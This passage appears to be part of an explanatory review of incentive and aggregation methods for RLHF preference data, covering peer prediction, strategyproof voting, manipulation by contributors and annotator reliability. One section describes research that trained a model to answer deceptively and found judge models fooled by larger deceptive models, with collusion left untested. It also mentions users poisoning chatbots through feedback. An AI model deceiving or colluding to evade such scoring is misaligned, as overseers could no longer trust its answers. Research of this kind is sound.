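Both figures are for written answers, and chatbot use is probably less common for simple votes, because a careless annotator can click on one of two responses faster than they can copy both into a chatbot. Random text would be obvious in a written answer, so a chatbot saves much more effort there.

Much of the feedback work at OpenAI now includes writing. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation, they summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible responses. One aim is to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, which users' own ratings had helped to create in GPT-4o.

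Some of OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for using AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three people who worked on OpenAI projects, the largest of which have more than ten thousand contractors. One said managers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and described the work as joyless. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which said its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts show that the problem exists, but nobody has published a count, so we don't know how common it is.

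Other contractors review the work for signs of AI, such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, AI detection programs are unreliable and reviewers may not use them. Reviewers have to judge the overall pattern and must not tell people what made them suspicious, in case that helps others avoid detection.

Human judgement can be unreliable too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly flag 5% of the other 900. The reviewers would flag 80 people who used AI and 45 who didn't, so 36% of those flagged would be innocent. Innocent people find it harder to defend themselves if they aren't told why they were flagged. The risk of losing a job unfairly also weakens the incentive to work honestly.

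Checking for AI use doesn't guarantee careful human work either. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Santy and colleagues think companies should put less effort into policing AI and more into making the work meaningful. They regard limited AI help with grammar or phrasing as harmless, which is reasonable when someone has already reached a judgement and wants to express it clearly. Using AI to make the judgement itself would be harder to justify, because the company is paying for a human opinion and could get a chatbot's for much less.

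Hidden AI use can also change which response wins. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer response A, while a popular chatbot always prefers response B. If a fifth of annotators copy the chatbot, A's share falls to 48% and the recorded majority wrongly favors B. Those annotators would all agree with one another, and they would also answer repeated questions consistently enough to pass a check.

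## Paying contributors according to one another's answers

When a preference pair has no known answer, a company can pay annotators according to how their answers compare with other people's. OpenAssistant did something similar when it based part of a writer's points on the opinions of reviewers and rankers. Economists use the term "peer prediction" for payment rules that use such comparisons to reward honest answers.

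### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays two annotators whenever they give the same answer. Suppose every task has two possible answers, A and B, each correct half the time, and two careful annotators are each independently right 80% of the time. They agree when both are right (64% of tasks) or both are wrong (4%). If each agreement earns them a dollar, they average 68 cents a task. If they both answer "A" every time without reading anything, they always agree and earn a dollar on every task.

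Under this rule, annotators can also earn less by answering honestly even when everyone else is honest. Suppose the correct answer is A on 90% of tasks, perhaps because most of the responses are harmless. An annotator reads one carefully and concludes that the answer is B. Because B is so rare, there is a 69% chance that this conclusion is wrong. The other annotator will answer B only 38% of the time, so the first would earn more by answering A.

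Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photo. If most people wouldn't know the species, the best-paid label is just "lynx". Paying for agreement therefore discourages people from reporting specialist knowledge, which is often what the company most needs.

### Subtracting the agreement that habits would produce

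Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, correct for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach without reading. In its simplest version, the score for a shared task is

$$\mathbf{1}[x_i = x_j] - \mathbf{1}[x_i' = x_j']$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two annotators' answers to the shared task, and $x_i'$ and $x_j'$ are their answers to two different tasks. Each bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. People who always answer "A" will match on different tasks as often as on the same one, so their bonuses and deductions cancel out. For the two annotators who are right 80% of the time on balanced tasks, the averages are as follows:

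| How the two people answer | Match on the same task | Match on different tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One honestly, one always "A" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both the reverse of what they think | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

The correction also helps the annotator who found a rare B. Answering B has a 38% chance of matching on the shared task but only a 26% chance of matching someone's answer to a different task, so it scores 0.12 on average. Answering A instead would score −0.12.

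Rewards shrink when one answer is much more common than the others. When the answer to 90% of tasks is A, careful annotators average 0.065 points a task. If reading carefully costs them 2 cents a task, each point must be worth at least 31 cents, compared with 11 cents on balanced tasks. Scores also depend a lot on luck. Over 100 balanced tasks, a careful annotator would score about 18 points, but chance would typically move the total by about 7.

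Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest, careful work is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. They assume that a careful annotator is right more than half the time and that the points are worth enough to cover the effort. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more, as long as annotators can't tell the tasks apart before reading them. Reversing every answer pays equally well if everyone does it, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and risky.

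Everyone guessing is also an equilibrium, because an annotator who works hard while the others guess still scores zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that anonymously mixing in a few trusted raters can remove this equilibrium. An annotator who might be compared with a trusted rater has some chance of earning points by reading carefully, but none by guessing.

However, this could be expensive. If 1% of comparisons are with a trusted rater who is also right 80% of the time, a worker who reads carefully while the others guess earns an average of 0.0018 points a task. A point would have to be worth about $11 to cover 2 cents of effort, and once everyone started working carefully, the company would be paying each worker $2 a task. With trusted raters in 10% of comparisons, the cost falls to 20 cents.

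### A rule for comparing several responses

This rule assumes that tasks are interchangeable before anyone reads them, but comparisons among the same few responses aren't, because someone who prefers A to C and C to B will probably prefer A to B. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this connection to design a payment rule that needs only one comparison from each person.

Suppose a model has written three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Maya compares A with B, Omar compares C with B, and Lena compares C with A. Each reports +1 for preferring the first answer in their pair and −1 for preferring the second. Maya's payment is

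$$s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

where $s_i$ is her report, $s_j$ is Omar's and $s_k$ is Lena's. She gains when her report matches Omar's and loses when it matches Lena's. If Maya prefers A to B, this is some evidence that A is good and B is bad. The third answer, C, is then more likely to beat B than to beat A, so Omar is more likely than Lena to report +1.

Maya receives 2 if the others report that A is better than C and C is better than B, which matches her choice of A over B. She loses 2 if they report B over C and C over A, and gets nothing if they rank C above both answers or below both.

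The rule depends on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people usually prefer A to C and C to B, they must prefer A to B more often than either. The Bradley-Terry model has this property whenever the scores differ. If A scores one point above C, and C one point above B, then A beats C 73% of the time, C beats B 73% of the time, and A beats B 88% of the time. Contributors who answer honestly would then earn an average of 0.33 across the three possible pairs, and those who answer randomly would earn nothing.

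*Carrot and Stick* gives an example in which this property does not hold. The best answer beats the middle one 90% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 90% of the time, but the best beats the worst only 60% of the time. Honest people would lose an average of 0.21 per comparison, and someone who reported the opposite of what they thought would gain 0.21.

When the property holds, Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and anyone who deviates alone earns less. It also pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, and the only one that pays equally well is everyone reversing their answers. They also show that no other formula works in every case where one person is more likely than another to agree with Maya, except versions of this one that rescale the payments or add an amount that Maya's report doesn't affect.

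The theorem assumes that people are similar enough for Maya's opinion to be a guide to Omar's and Lena's. If Maya loves new technology and the other two distrust it, she may earn more by lying about which phone feature she prefers. The theorem also assumes that people know what they think without effort. The rule needs at least three responses to the same prompt, compared in overlapping pairs, so a project that collects one pair per prompt would have to gather more comparisons to use it.

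### Tests on sushi and pop music

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the formula on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They concentrated on 249 women aged 30 to 49 with similar backgrounds who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random and calculated her payment. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

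With the real rankings, 76% of the women would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The figure for all 5,000 people in the survey was 78.5%. Strong transitivity, the formula's main assumption, held for only 69% of the possible sets of three among the 249 women, so the formula seems to tolerate some violations.

The average payment was 0.14, and chance would typically shift a person's payment by about as much. Many of the honest people who earned nothing may have been unlucky, while others probably had unusual tastes. Annotators are unlikely to accept negative pay. Adding 2 to every payment solves this without changing the incentives, but an honest person would then receive 2.14 on average and a guesser 2.00, a difference of only 7%.

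A version for social networks pays people when they agree with a friend and reduces their payment when they agree with someone who isn't a friend. The researchers tried it on 1,892 users of the music service Last.fm, treating whether someone often listened to a particular artist as their answer. For Lady Gaga, 76% of users would have earned a positive amount, with an average of 0.37. For the Beatles, the average was 0.14, apparently because friends agreed less about them.

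Nobody received these payments, and the people who supplied the data didn't know the formula existed. The tests show that the formula would have rewarded honest answers, but they can't show whether it would make people more honest.

### More than one equilibrium

Contributors will follow an equilibrium only if they expect one another to follow it. If a rule has several equilibria, contributors have to guess which one the others will choose, and they may settle on whichever pays best or is easiest to spot. Early peer prediction rules made honesty an equilibrium, but they often paid more if everyone gave the same answer regardless of what they thought. Under the newer rules, neither constant answers nor random guesses pay more than honesty.

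These rules don't fix the problem when everyone can see the same cue. Suppose all the annotators choose the longer response, which appears on the left half the time. They agree on every shared task but on only half of different ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 0.50 a task. That is nearly three times the honest score of 0.18, even though they only glance at each pair. If the longer response is better 60% of the time, a careful reader among them would agree with the others on 56% of shared tasks and score 0.06.

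Picking the longer response also doubles the average payment in the Bradley-Terry example of the comparison rule, from 0.33 to 0.67. The theorems don't cover this because they assume that answers depend only on a person's own judgement or on chance. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), which extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to questions with more than two answers, acknowledges that coordinating on an unintended signal may pay better than honesty. This is a serious weakness for preference data because annotators already tend to favour long responses.

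### The trick-or-treat experiment

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) was the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. It tested Jurca and Faltings's 2009 rule with 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk.

Players imagined that they were children collecting sweets at Halloween. The computer secretly chose one of two equally likely houses. At one, 20% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears, while at the other 70% were M&M's. Each player privately received a random sweet from the chosen house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid them according to their own claim and the claim of another player:

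| Player's claim | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player who has a gummy bear and thinks the others are honest should expect about $0.90 for telling the truth and $0.57 for lying. But if the others always claim M&M's, that player earns $0.30 for telling the truth and $1.50 for lying. Players average $0.91 each when everyone is honest, so a group can earn much more by always claiming M&M's.

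Groups of three played 20 rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims after each one. Each player received a dollar plus their average winnings. The share of groups in which everyone was always claiming M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of groups ended up with everyone telling the truth.

Gao and colleagues then tried to make this kind of coordination less attractive. When a unanimous claim paid the same for either sweet, 36% of the groups settled on claiming gummy bears, the more common one. In another version, four players would earn $0.15 each if they all made the same claim, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Very few groups coordinated on a single claim, but none became fully honest. More complicated payments seem to have confused people or encouraged them to experiment.

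For comparison, 411 people received a flat $0.90 a round whatever they claimed, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. Between 15% and 20% did so in the three versions for which the researchers report this figure. Comparing individuals is fairer than comparing the share of honest groups, because a single liar makes a whole group count as dishonest.

The main objection, which Gao and colleagues raise themselves, is that honesty required no effort. Players could see which sweet they had, so telling the truth was easiest, and the payments mostly gave them a reason to consider alternatives. But someone judging two long answers has to read them before forming an opinion, and flat pay gives that person no direct reason to do so. The experiment therefore doesn't show that flat pay would work better for preference data.

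The conditions also favoured coordination. Players stayed in the same group for 20 rounds and could learn from one another's claims, while annotators usually work separately and don't know who else will see a pair. People on flat pay played alone, so part of the difference may come from their not seeing anyone else lie. The experiment also tested an older rule, so it isn't direct evidence about the rules of Dasgupta and Ghosh or of Chen, Feng and Yu.

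*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that multiple equilibria may partly explain the result. A better experiment would use tasks that take effort, match people with new partners each time, and compare a flat rate with one of the newer rules at the same average pay.

### Rules that people can understand

Other experiments have had better results. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often under a truth serum, a rule under which people also predict how others will answer. Lehmann describes a randomised trial in which 1,284 people on Prolific made forecasts. Some were told that they would earn the most by matching the predictions of a group of proven forecasters, and their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people with no such incentive.

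That instruction is easy to follow, and the comparison group had a reputation for being right, so participants had good reason to think that honest effort was the best way to match its answers. A company that uses expert reviews could describe them to annotators in the same way, but annotators who expected to disagree with the experts would still have a reason to guess the experts' answers.

After reviewing more than 25 peer prediction rules, Lehmann concludes that the evidence that they make people more truthful is "limited and generally weak", and doesn't yet recommend using them. He blames the rules' complexity, because an incentive can't work if people don't understand how their answers affect their pay. Instead of explaining the formula, a company could just tell annotators that honesty pays best, but this would work only if the annotators believed it.

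### Why a pass mark can break the guarantee

The theorems are about average scores, so they apply only if pay rises in proportion to the score. Companies often prefer to pay a fixed bonus to everyone above a pass mark. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a bonus can make dishonesty more profitable than honesty.

Suppose two annotators answer the same two questions, and the company uses each question once for the bonus and once for the deduction. Someone who always answers "A" scores 0 every time. An honest annotator who is right 80% of the time scores 1 in 23% of cases, 0 in 72% and −1 in 5%, so the average is still 0.18. But if the company pays a bonus for any score of 0 or above, the person who always answers "A" always gets it, while the honest annotator misses it 5% of the time.

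Raising the pass mark to 1 would solve the problem here, but a high pass mark can cause trouble under other rules. Under one rule, which pays more for agreeing on a rare answer, contributors have the best chance of the top score if they always give that answer, even though doing so lowers their average score.

Zhang and colleagues look for rules under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any pass mark. The easiest solution is a lottery in which a higher score gives a better chance of winning a prize. In the two-question example, the company could rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and use the result as the chance of winning. An honest annotator would win 59% of the time, and one who always answered "A" would win 50%. Annotators can't exploit the spread of the scores, because the only outcomes are winning and losing.

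The drawback is that luck often makes careless people win over careful ones. Dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each reduces the role of luck. With 25 groups, a person's total winnings reflect their effort five times as clearly as the result of a single lottery does.

Their other solution, enforced agreement, sets a quota for each answer. If the quota is 50 As and 50 Bs and someone answers "A" 100 times, the software changes 50 of those answers, chosen at random, to B before scoring. It then pays for simple agreement with another person. Someone who always answers "A" now matches an honest annotator only half the time, while two honest annotators match about 67% of the time. The researchers prove that honesty gives the best chance of reaching any pass mark if there are two possible answers and people's honest answers tend to agree. The proof doesn't extend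 to three or more possible answers.

In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, combining enforced agreement with a pass mark was the cheapest way to get a given level of effort. The simulated workers understood the rule and chose their effort to maximise their earnings, so the savings with real people could be much smaller. The proof also covers only the case where one person deviates and the others stay honest, but two people who both pick the longer response would roughly meet the quota and agree on nearly every pair.

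### Peer prediction between language models

Researchers have also applied peer prediction to language models' answers, where they can at least be sure that the payment affects behaviour, because it is the training signal. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question and use a small model as the scorer. The scorer estimates how likely one model's answer is, then estimates this again after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

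$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

where $A_s$ is the answer receiving the score and $A_t$ is the answer that the scorer tries to predict. If reading $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 10% to 40%, the score is 1.39. The idea is that a true and informative explanation makes other models' answers easier to predict than a false or vague one does.

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that scored the answers had only 135 million parameters and never saw the correct answers. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

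The method also detected deception better when the scorer was much smaller than the models it scored, and it still worked when those models were over 100 times larger. Judge models did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. A capable model can fool a judge because the judge has to assess whether an answer is right, while the scorer in peer prediction only has to assess how one answer relates to another.

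Qiu and colleagues don't prove that the method can withstand models that collude, and only one of the four models in their training experiment was told to deceive. Models can also make the same mistakes without colluding, since many of them were trained on similar text. If most of them have learned the same falsehood, an answer that repeats it will help the scorer predict the other models' answers and will earn a high score.

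## Contributors who try to steer the model

Payment rules such as peer prediction are meant for contributors who want money and don't mind how the model turns out. But some contributors do care, such as a teacher who wants a chatbot to explain things at length or a campaigner who wants it to take their side. These people can gain by exaggerating their preferences even if nobody pays them.

### Averages and medians

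Suppose five people tell a developer how long a chatbot's answers should be. They want 100, 150, 200, 250 and 500 words. If they are honest and the developer averages their reports, the result is 240 words. The person who wants 500 can raise it to 340 by claiming to want 1,000.

The others can exaggerate too. If the form accepts any number from 0 to 1,000, the reports could settle at 0, 0, 0, 250 and 1,000. At that point, no contributor can bring the average closer to the length they want by changing only their own report. The average is 250, ten words from the average honest reports would give, but four of the five reports are false. A developer who wanted to know the range of tastes, perhaps to offer a short and a long version, would learn very little from them.

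If the developer takes the median instead, the result is 200, and it stays at 200 when the last person claims 1,000. That person can only change it by claiming less than 200, which would make the answers even shorter. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

The median achieves this by ignoring how far people are from the result. Even if the last person needed 5,000 words, the result would still be 200. If annoyance grows with the square of the distance, the five people's total annoyance is about 8% higher at 200 words than at 240. The median also wastes information when everyone is estimating the same quantity. If their errors are normally distributed and the group is large, the median needs about 57% more people to be as precise as the average.

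*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) compared the average and the median in a laboratory experiment. In groups of five, 120 people proposed how to divide 100 units of money among three projects, and each person earned more if the result was close to a target that the researchers had given them. Under the average, people tended to make extreme proposals when the best strategy was easy to see. None of the 288 averages matched the result of honest proposals, compared with 39 of the 288 medians. Groups also earned more under the median, though many people still made dishonest proposals, often when their proposal did not affect the result.

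Medians cause problems when several quantities depend on one another. If three people want to split 100 units of money among three projects as 50–50–0, 50–0–50 and 0–50–50, the median for each project is 50, and the total is 150. Puppe and Rollmann scaled the medians to fit the budget, but scaling can again let people gain by lying. In one of their examples, a person who wants 20–20–60 gets exactly that by asking for 35–35–30. None of the participants managed to exploit this.

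### Steering with votes on pairs

Most contributors choose between two responses, so they can't exaggerate by giving an extreme score, but they can still vote against a rival of their favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that standard RLHF can behave like a Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by how often it beats the others, and that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

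Contributors can sometimes help the response they like most by voting for the one they like least. If five contributors compare responses A, B and C in every pair, the response with the most wins comes first. Three of them rank the responses B, A, C from best to worst, and two rank them A, B, C. Honest votes give B eight wins and A seven. If the two who like A best vote for C over B, B drops to six wins and A comes first.

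*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more reassuring result. It compares training on pooled votes with a lottery that picks a random contributor for each pair of responses and follows that person's vote. Under the paper's assumptions, both methods benefit or harm each contributor by exactly the same amount on average. In the lottery, voting for the response you like less can only hurt you, so ordinary RLHF is also strategyproof if people always vote for the response they prefer.

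This result assumes that the finished model faces the same choices as the contributors did, and that it sometimes gives the less popular response. The result doesn't cover a model that always gives the highest-scoring response, such as the one in the example with A, B and C.

Real votes also vary, and the Bradley-Terry model treats that variation as a sign of a weak preference. Suppose Nina slightly prefers short answers and picks them 60% of the time, while Karl strongly prefers long ones and picks short ones 5% of the time. If they vote equally often, 32.5% of their combined votes go to the short answer. If Nina starts picking the short answer every time, the share rises to 52.5%. She has exaggerated her preference without voting against it, and the developer can't tell whether she is voting strategically or just reading more carefully.

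Like the median, a lottery ignores how strong people's preferences are. If a small group cares intensely about something and everyone else mildly disagrees, a lottery can lose almost all the benefit of the best compromise. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses on four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses.

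### Strategyproofness and its cost

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define strategyproofness for model training. For every contributor $i$, every way of misreporting and every set of votes from the others, honesty must do at least as well:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\mathcal{D}_i^*,\mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i,\mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big]$$

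Here $\mathcal{D}_i^*$ is contributor $i$'s honest votes, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i$ is their dishonest ones, and $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ is everyone else's. Training on all the votes produces the model $\hat\pi$, and $J_i$ measures how much contributor $i$ likes it. A weaker version, $\varepsilon$-strategyproofness, lets a contributor gain up to $\varepsilon$ by voting dishonestly. The definition assumes that honest votes vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so Nina's new consistency would count as misreporting.

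Two methods designed for contributors with different preferences let a contributor gain by misreporting their own. Pessimistic Social Welfare targets average satisfaction, and MaxMin-RLHF targets the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. Suppose Pessimistic Social Welfare is used with two contributors, one who cares only about clarity and one who cares only about humour. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on humour. With honest reports, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first contributor pretends to dislike humour as much as they like clarity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first contributor's actual satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF.

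In the worst case, one strategic contributor can ruin the model for everyone else. Suppose ten people each care about accuracy with a strength of 1, and an eleventh only wants the model to mention a certain brand. Response A is accurate. Response B is inaccurate but hints at the brand and is full of emojis, which nobody actually cares about. If the eleventh person claims to love emojis with a strength of 11, B beats A by 11 to 10. The other ten then lose everything they wanted so that the liar can gain a little. Limiting how strong a preference anyone can claim would block this lie but would also understate preferences that really are strong.

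Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ contributors, a strategyproof method may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to voting rules that don't involve chance and can produce at least three outcomes. The only strategyproof rules of this kind always follow one fixed person's preferences. If that person slightly prefers A to B, while nine others love B and get nothing from A, the rule picks A, and total satisfaction is 1 when almost 10 was possible. Adding chance to the rule doesn't remove the limit.

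This limit doesn't apply to the median of word counts because everyone in that example prefers results closer to their own number. People's preferences over whole responses rarely follow such a simple order. The drawback is much smaller when contributors broadly agree.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that produces a better model by allowing contributors a small incentive to lie. It first estimates how much weight each contributor gives to each feature of a response, with a margin of error. This is a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), meaning the weights that make the contributor's recorded votes most probable. For each feature, the algorithm then takes the median weight across contributors. Finally, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

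In the emoji example, ten of the eleven people give emojis a weight of zero. The median is therefore zero, and the lie fails.

A contributor's gain from lying is at most proportional to $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring minor terms. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each person makes, and $\kappa$ is small if those comparisons cover the full range of what the model might do. If each person made four times as many comparisons, this limit would halve.

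With $k$ contributors making $n$ comparisons each, the model's shortfall from the best possible one has two parts, which scale roughly as $\sqrt{d/k}$ and $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Adding contributors reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of contributors doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may do better in practice.

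The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Each person's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows. The model must also be able to adjust every feature independently, which rules out trade-offs such as brevity against detail. Puppe and Rollmann had the same difficulty with a fixed budget. The algorithm also needs many votes from each person, but Arena's public records average fewer than four per voter identifier.

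The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how real contributors would respond. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits the gain from misreporting rather than eliminating it, on the grounds that strict strategyproofness is usually too restrictive.

### Weighting people by their past accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust each contributor's influence over time. In each round, contributors report how likely it is that the first response in each pair is better. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of these reports, releases it and learns from customers which response was actually better. Each contributor's weight then changes as follows:

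$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat p_{ij} - p_j\big)^2\right)$$

Here $w_i^t$ is contributor $i$'s weight in round $t$, $m$ is the number of pairs and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability that contributor reports for pair $j$. The outcome $p_j$ is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. The constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly mistakes reduce a contributor's weight.

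Because the errors are squared, contributors do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks the first response has a 70% chance of being better expects an average squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they report 100%. With $\alpha$ at 0.12, about what Hao and Duan's formula recommends for five contributors and 100 rounds, the honest contributor would end up with about three times the weight of the one who exaggerates.

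Hao and Duan prove that the weighted system eventually does about as well, per round, as relying on the most accurate contributor from the start. A plain average does not achieve this. Their simulations support the result, but used randomly generated preferences and outcomes rather than data from real contributors.

The surprising result that the median isn't strategyproof comes from assuming that contributors want weight for its own sake. Under that assumption, contributors compete to report the median, so they all converge on the same number whatever they think. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people who misreport usually care about the finished language model. Such a person could answer ordinary questions honestly for months to build up weight, then lie about the one subject that matters to them.

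The method also needs an outcome to compare the reports with. Without one, the developer can't tell an exaggeration from an unusual but honest opinion. The developer can check code by running it, but for jokes or political answers the main available standard is what customers like, which can reward flattery. If most customers prefer long answers, a contributor who honestly prefers short ones will lose influence. Using other contributors' answers as the standard would bring back the problems of peer prediction.

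### Who would try to steer a model?

People change their behaviour when they know they are training AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked 213 people to accept or reject offers for splitting $10. If they rejected an offer, neither side got anything. Participants who thought their choices would train an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. In a second experiment, people did this even when they would never encounter the AI themselves. But the sacrifice was tiny, because participants in the first experiment received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

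The same team reported similar behaviour across five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). According to WashU, the researchers' university, participants kept behaving this way after learning that they were no longer training the AI. They wanted to make AI fairer, so their choices may have reflected what they wanted from it better than their ordinary behaviour did.

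Others have worse aims. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist, and it was offline within 16 hours.

However, hostile users don't necessarily vote dishonestly. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, studied the public release of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, where about 30% of participants were hostile or tried to trick the bot. Paid raters judged a sample of the bot's replies. In ordinary conversations, they judged 91.7% of the replies with a thumbs-up to be good, compared with 84.8% of those users left unrated. In hostile conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%. A thumbs-up from a hostile user was therefore less informative, but replies that received one were still more likely to be good than unrated replies.

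An anonymous volunteer usually has little reason to plan a careful lie, since one vote among millions barely matters. Voters outside the laboratory may also be less calculating. Puppe and Rollmann (2022) let students divide real money between a bike shop and a campus garden, and found much less strategic behaviour than in laboratory studies (*Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*). But one persistent person might still matter. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user's feedback could shift small open models, although the effect on most free-text answers was weak and they couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems (*LLM Hypnosis*).

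Organised groups and companies are a more serious threat because they can control many accounts and have more to gain. Groups have already coordinated ratings on Community Notes, and model developers have a motive to manipulate public leaderboards. A company could also profit if a chatbot recommended its products.

A median offers little protection against one person using many accounts. In the word-count example, the person who wants 500 words could open four extra accounts and report 500 from all five, which would raise the median from 200 to 500. Checking identities would make this harder, but it would have the same drawbacks as Arena's login.

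The main gap in the evidence is how often groups of contributors try to influence training, and how often they succeed. Developers publish little about how they filter users' votes or how much those votes affect the model. A successful campaign may also look like a real change in public taste, so even the developer might not notice it.

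## Telling careless answers from real disagreement

A developer can't see why people voted as they did, but patterns of agreement in the finished dataset can help identify careless votes. Careful readers tend to agree with one another, while someone who guesses disagrees with others at random. Statistical methods can use this difference to estimate each contributor's reliability after collection and give careless votes less weight. These methods work well when the questions have right answers, but they can misclassify a minority as careless when people want different things.

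### Estimating the answers and the errors together

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the right answers and each person's accuracy together, which is useful when a developer knows neither. The method starts by treating the majority label on each item as correct. It then counts how often each person disagrees with those labels, with a separate count for each kind of mistake, such as calling a harmless response harmful. Next, it recalculates how likely each label is to be correct, giving more weight to people with low error rates. The new labels change the error rates, so both steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

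The result can overrule a majority. Suppose Ines is right 90% of the time, Joel and Ruth are each right 60% of the time, and half of all responses are harmful. Ines marks a response as harmful and the other two mark it as harmless. The odds that it is harmful are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

or a probability of 80%. Her vote carries more weight than five of theirs.

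This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If Joel and Ruth both judge responses by length, they will agree on most items, and with only three people the method would label Ines as the careless one.

### A reliability term in the Bradley-Terry model

Preference pairs need a slightly different version, because the aim is to give each response a score. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add one number per person to the Bradley-Terry model:

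$$P(w \succ l \mid s) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\beta_s$ is the reliability of person $s$, from −1 to 1. If one response scores 2 points above the other, a person with a reliability of 1 prefers it 88% of the time. This falls to 73% at a reliability of 0.5 and to 50% at 0, where the person is guessing. At −1 it is 12%, because the person is deliberately picking the worse response.

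Their algorithm, BoRaEM, alternates between the two unknowns. With the scores held fixed, it estimates each person's reliability as

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i\, d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the score of the response the person chose minus the score of the one they rejected, and $\kappa_i$ is a weight that shrinks when the model already expects a lopsided result. A careful person's gaps are mostly positive, so they add up. A guesser's gaps cancel out. The algorithm then holds the reliabilities fixed and recalculates the scores, so that a guesser's votes hardly count.

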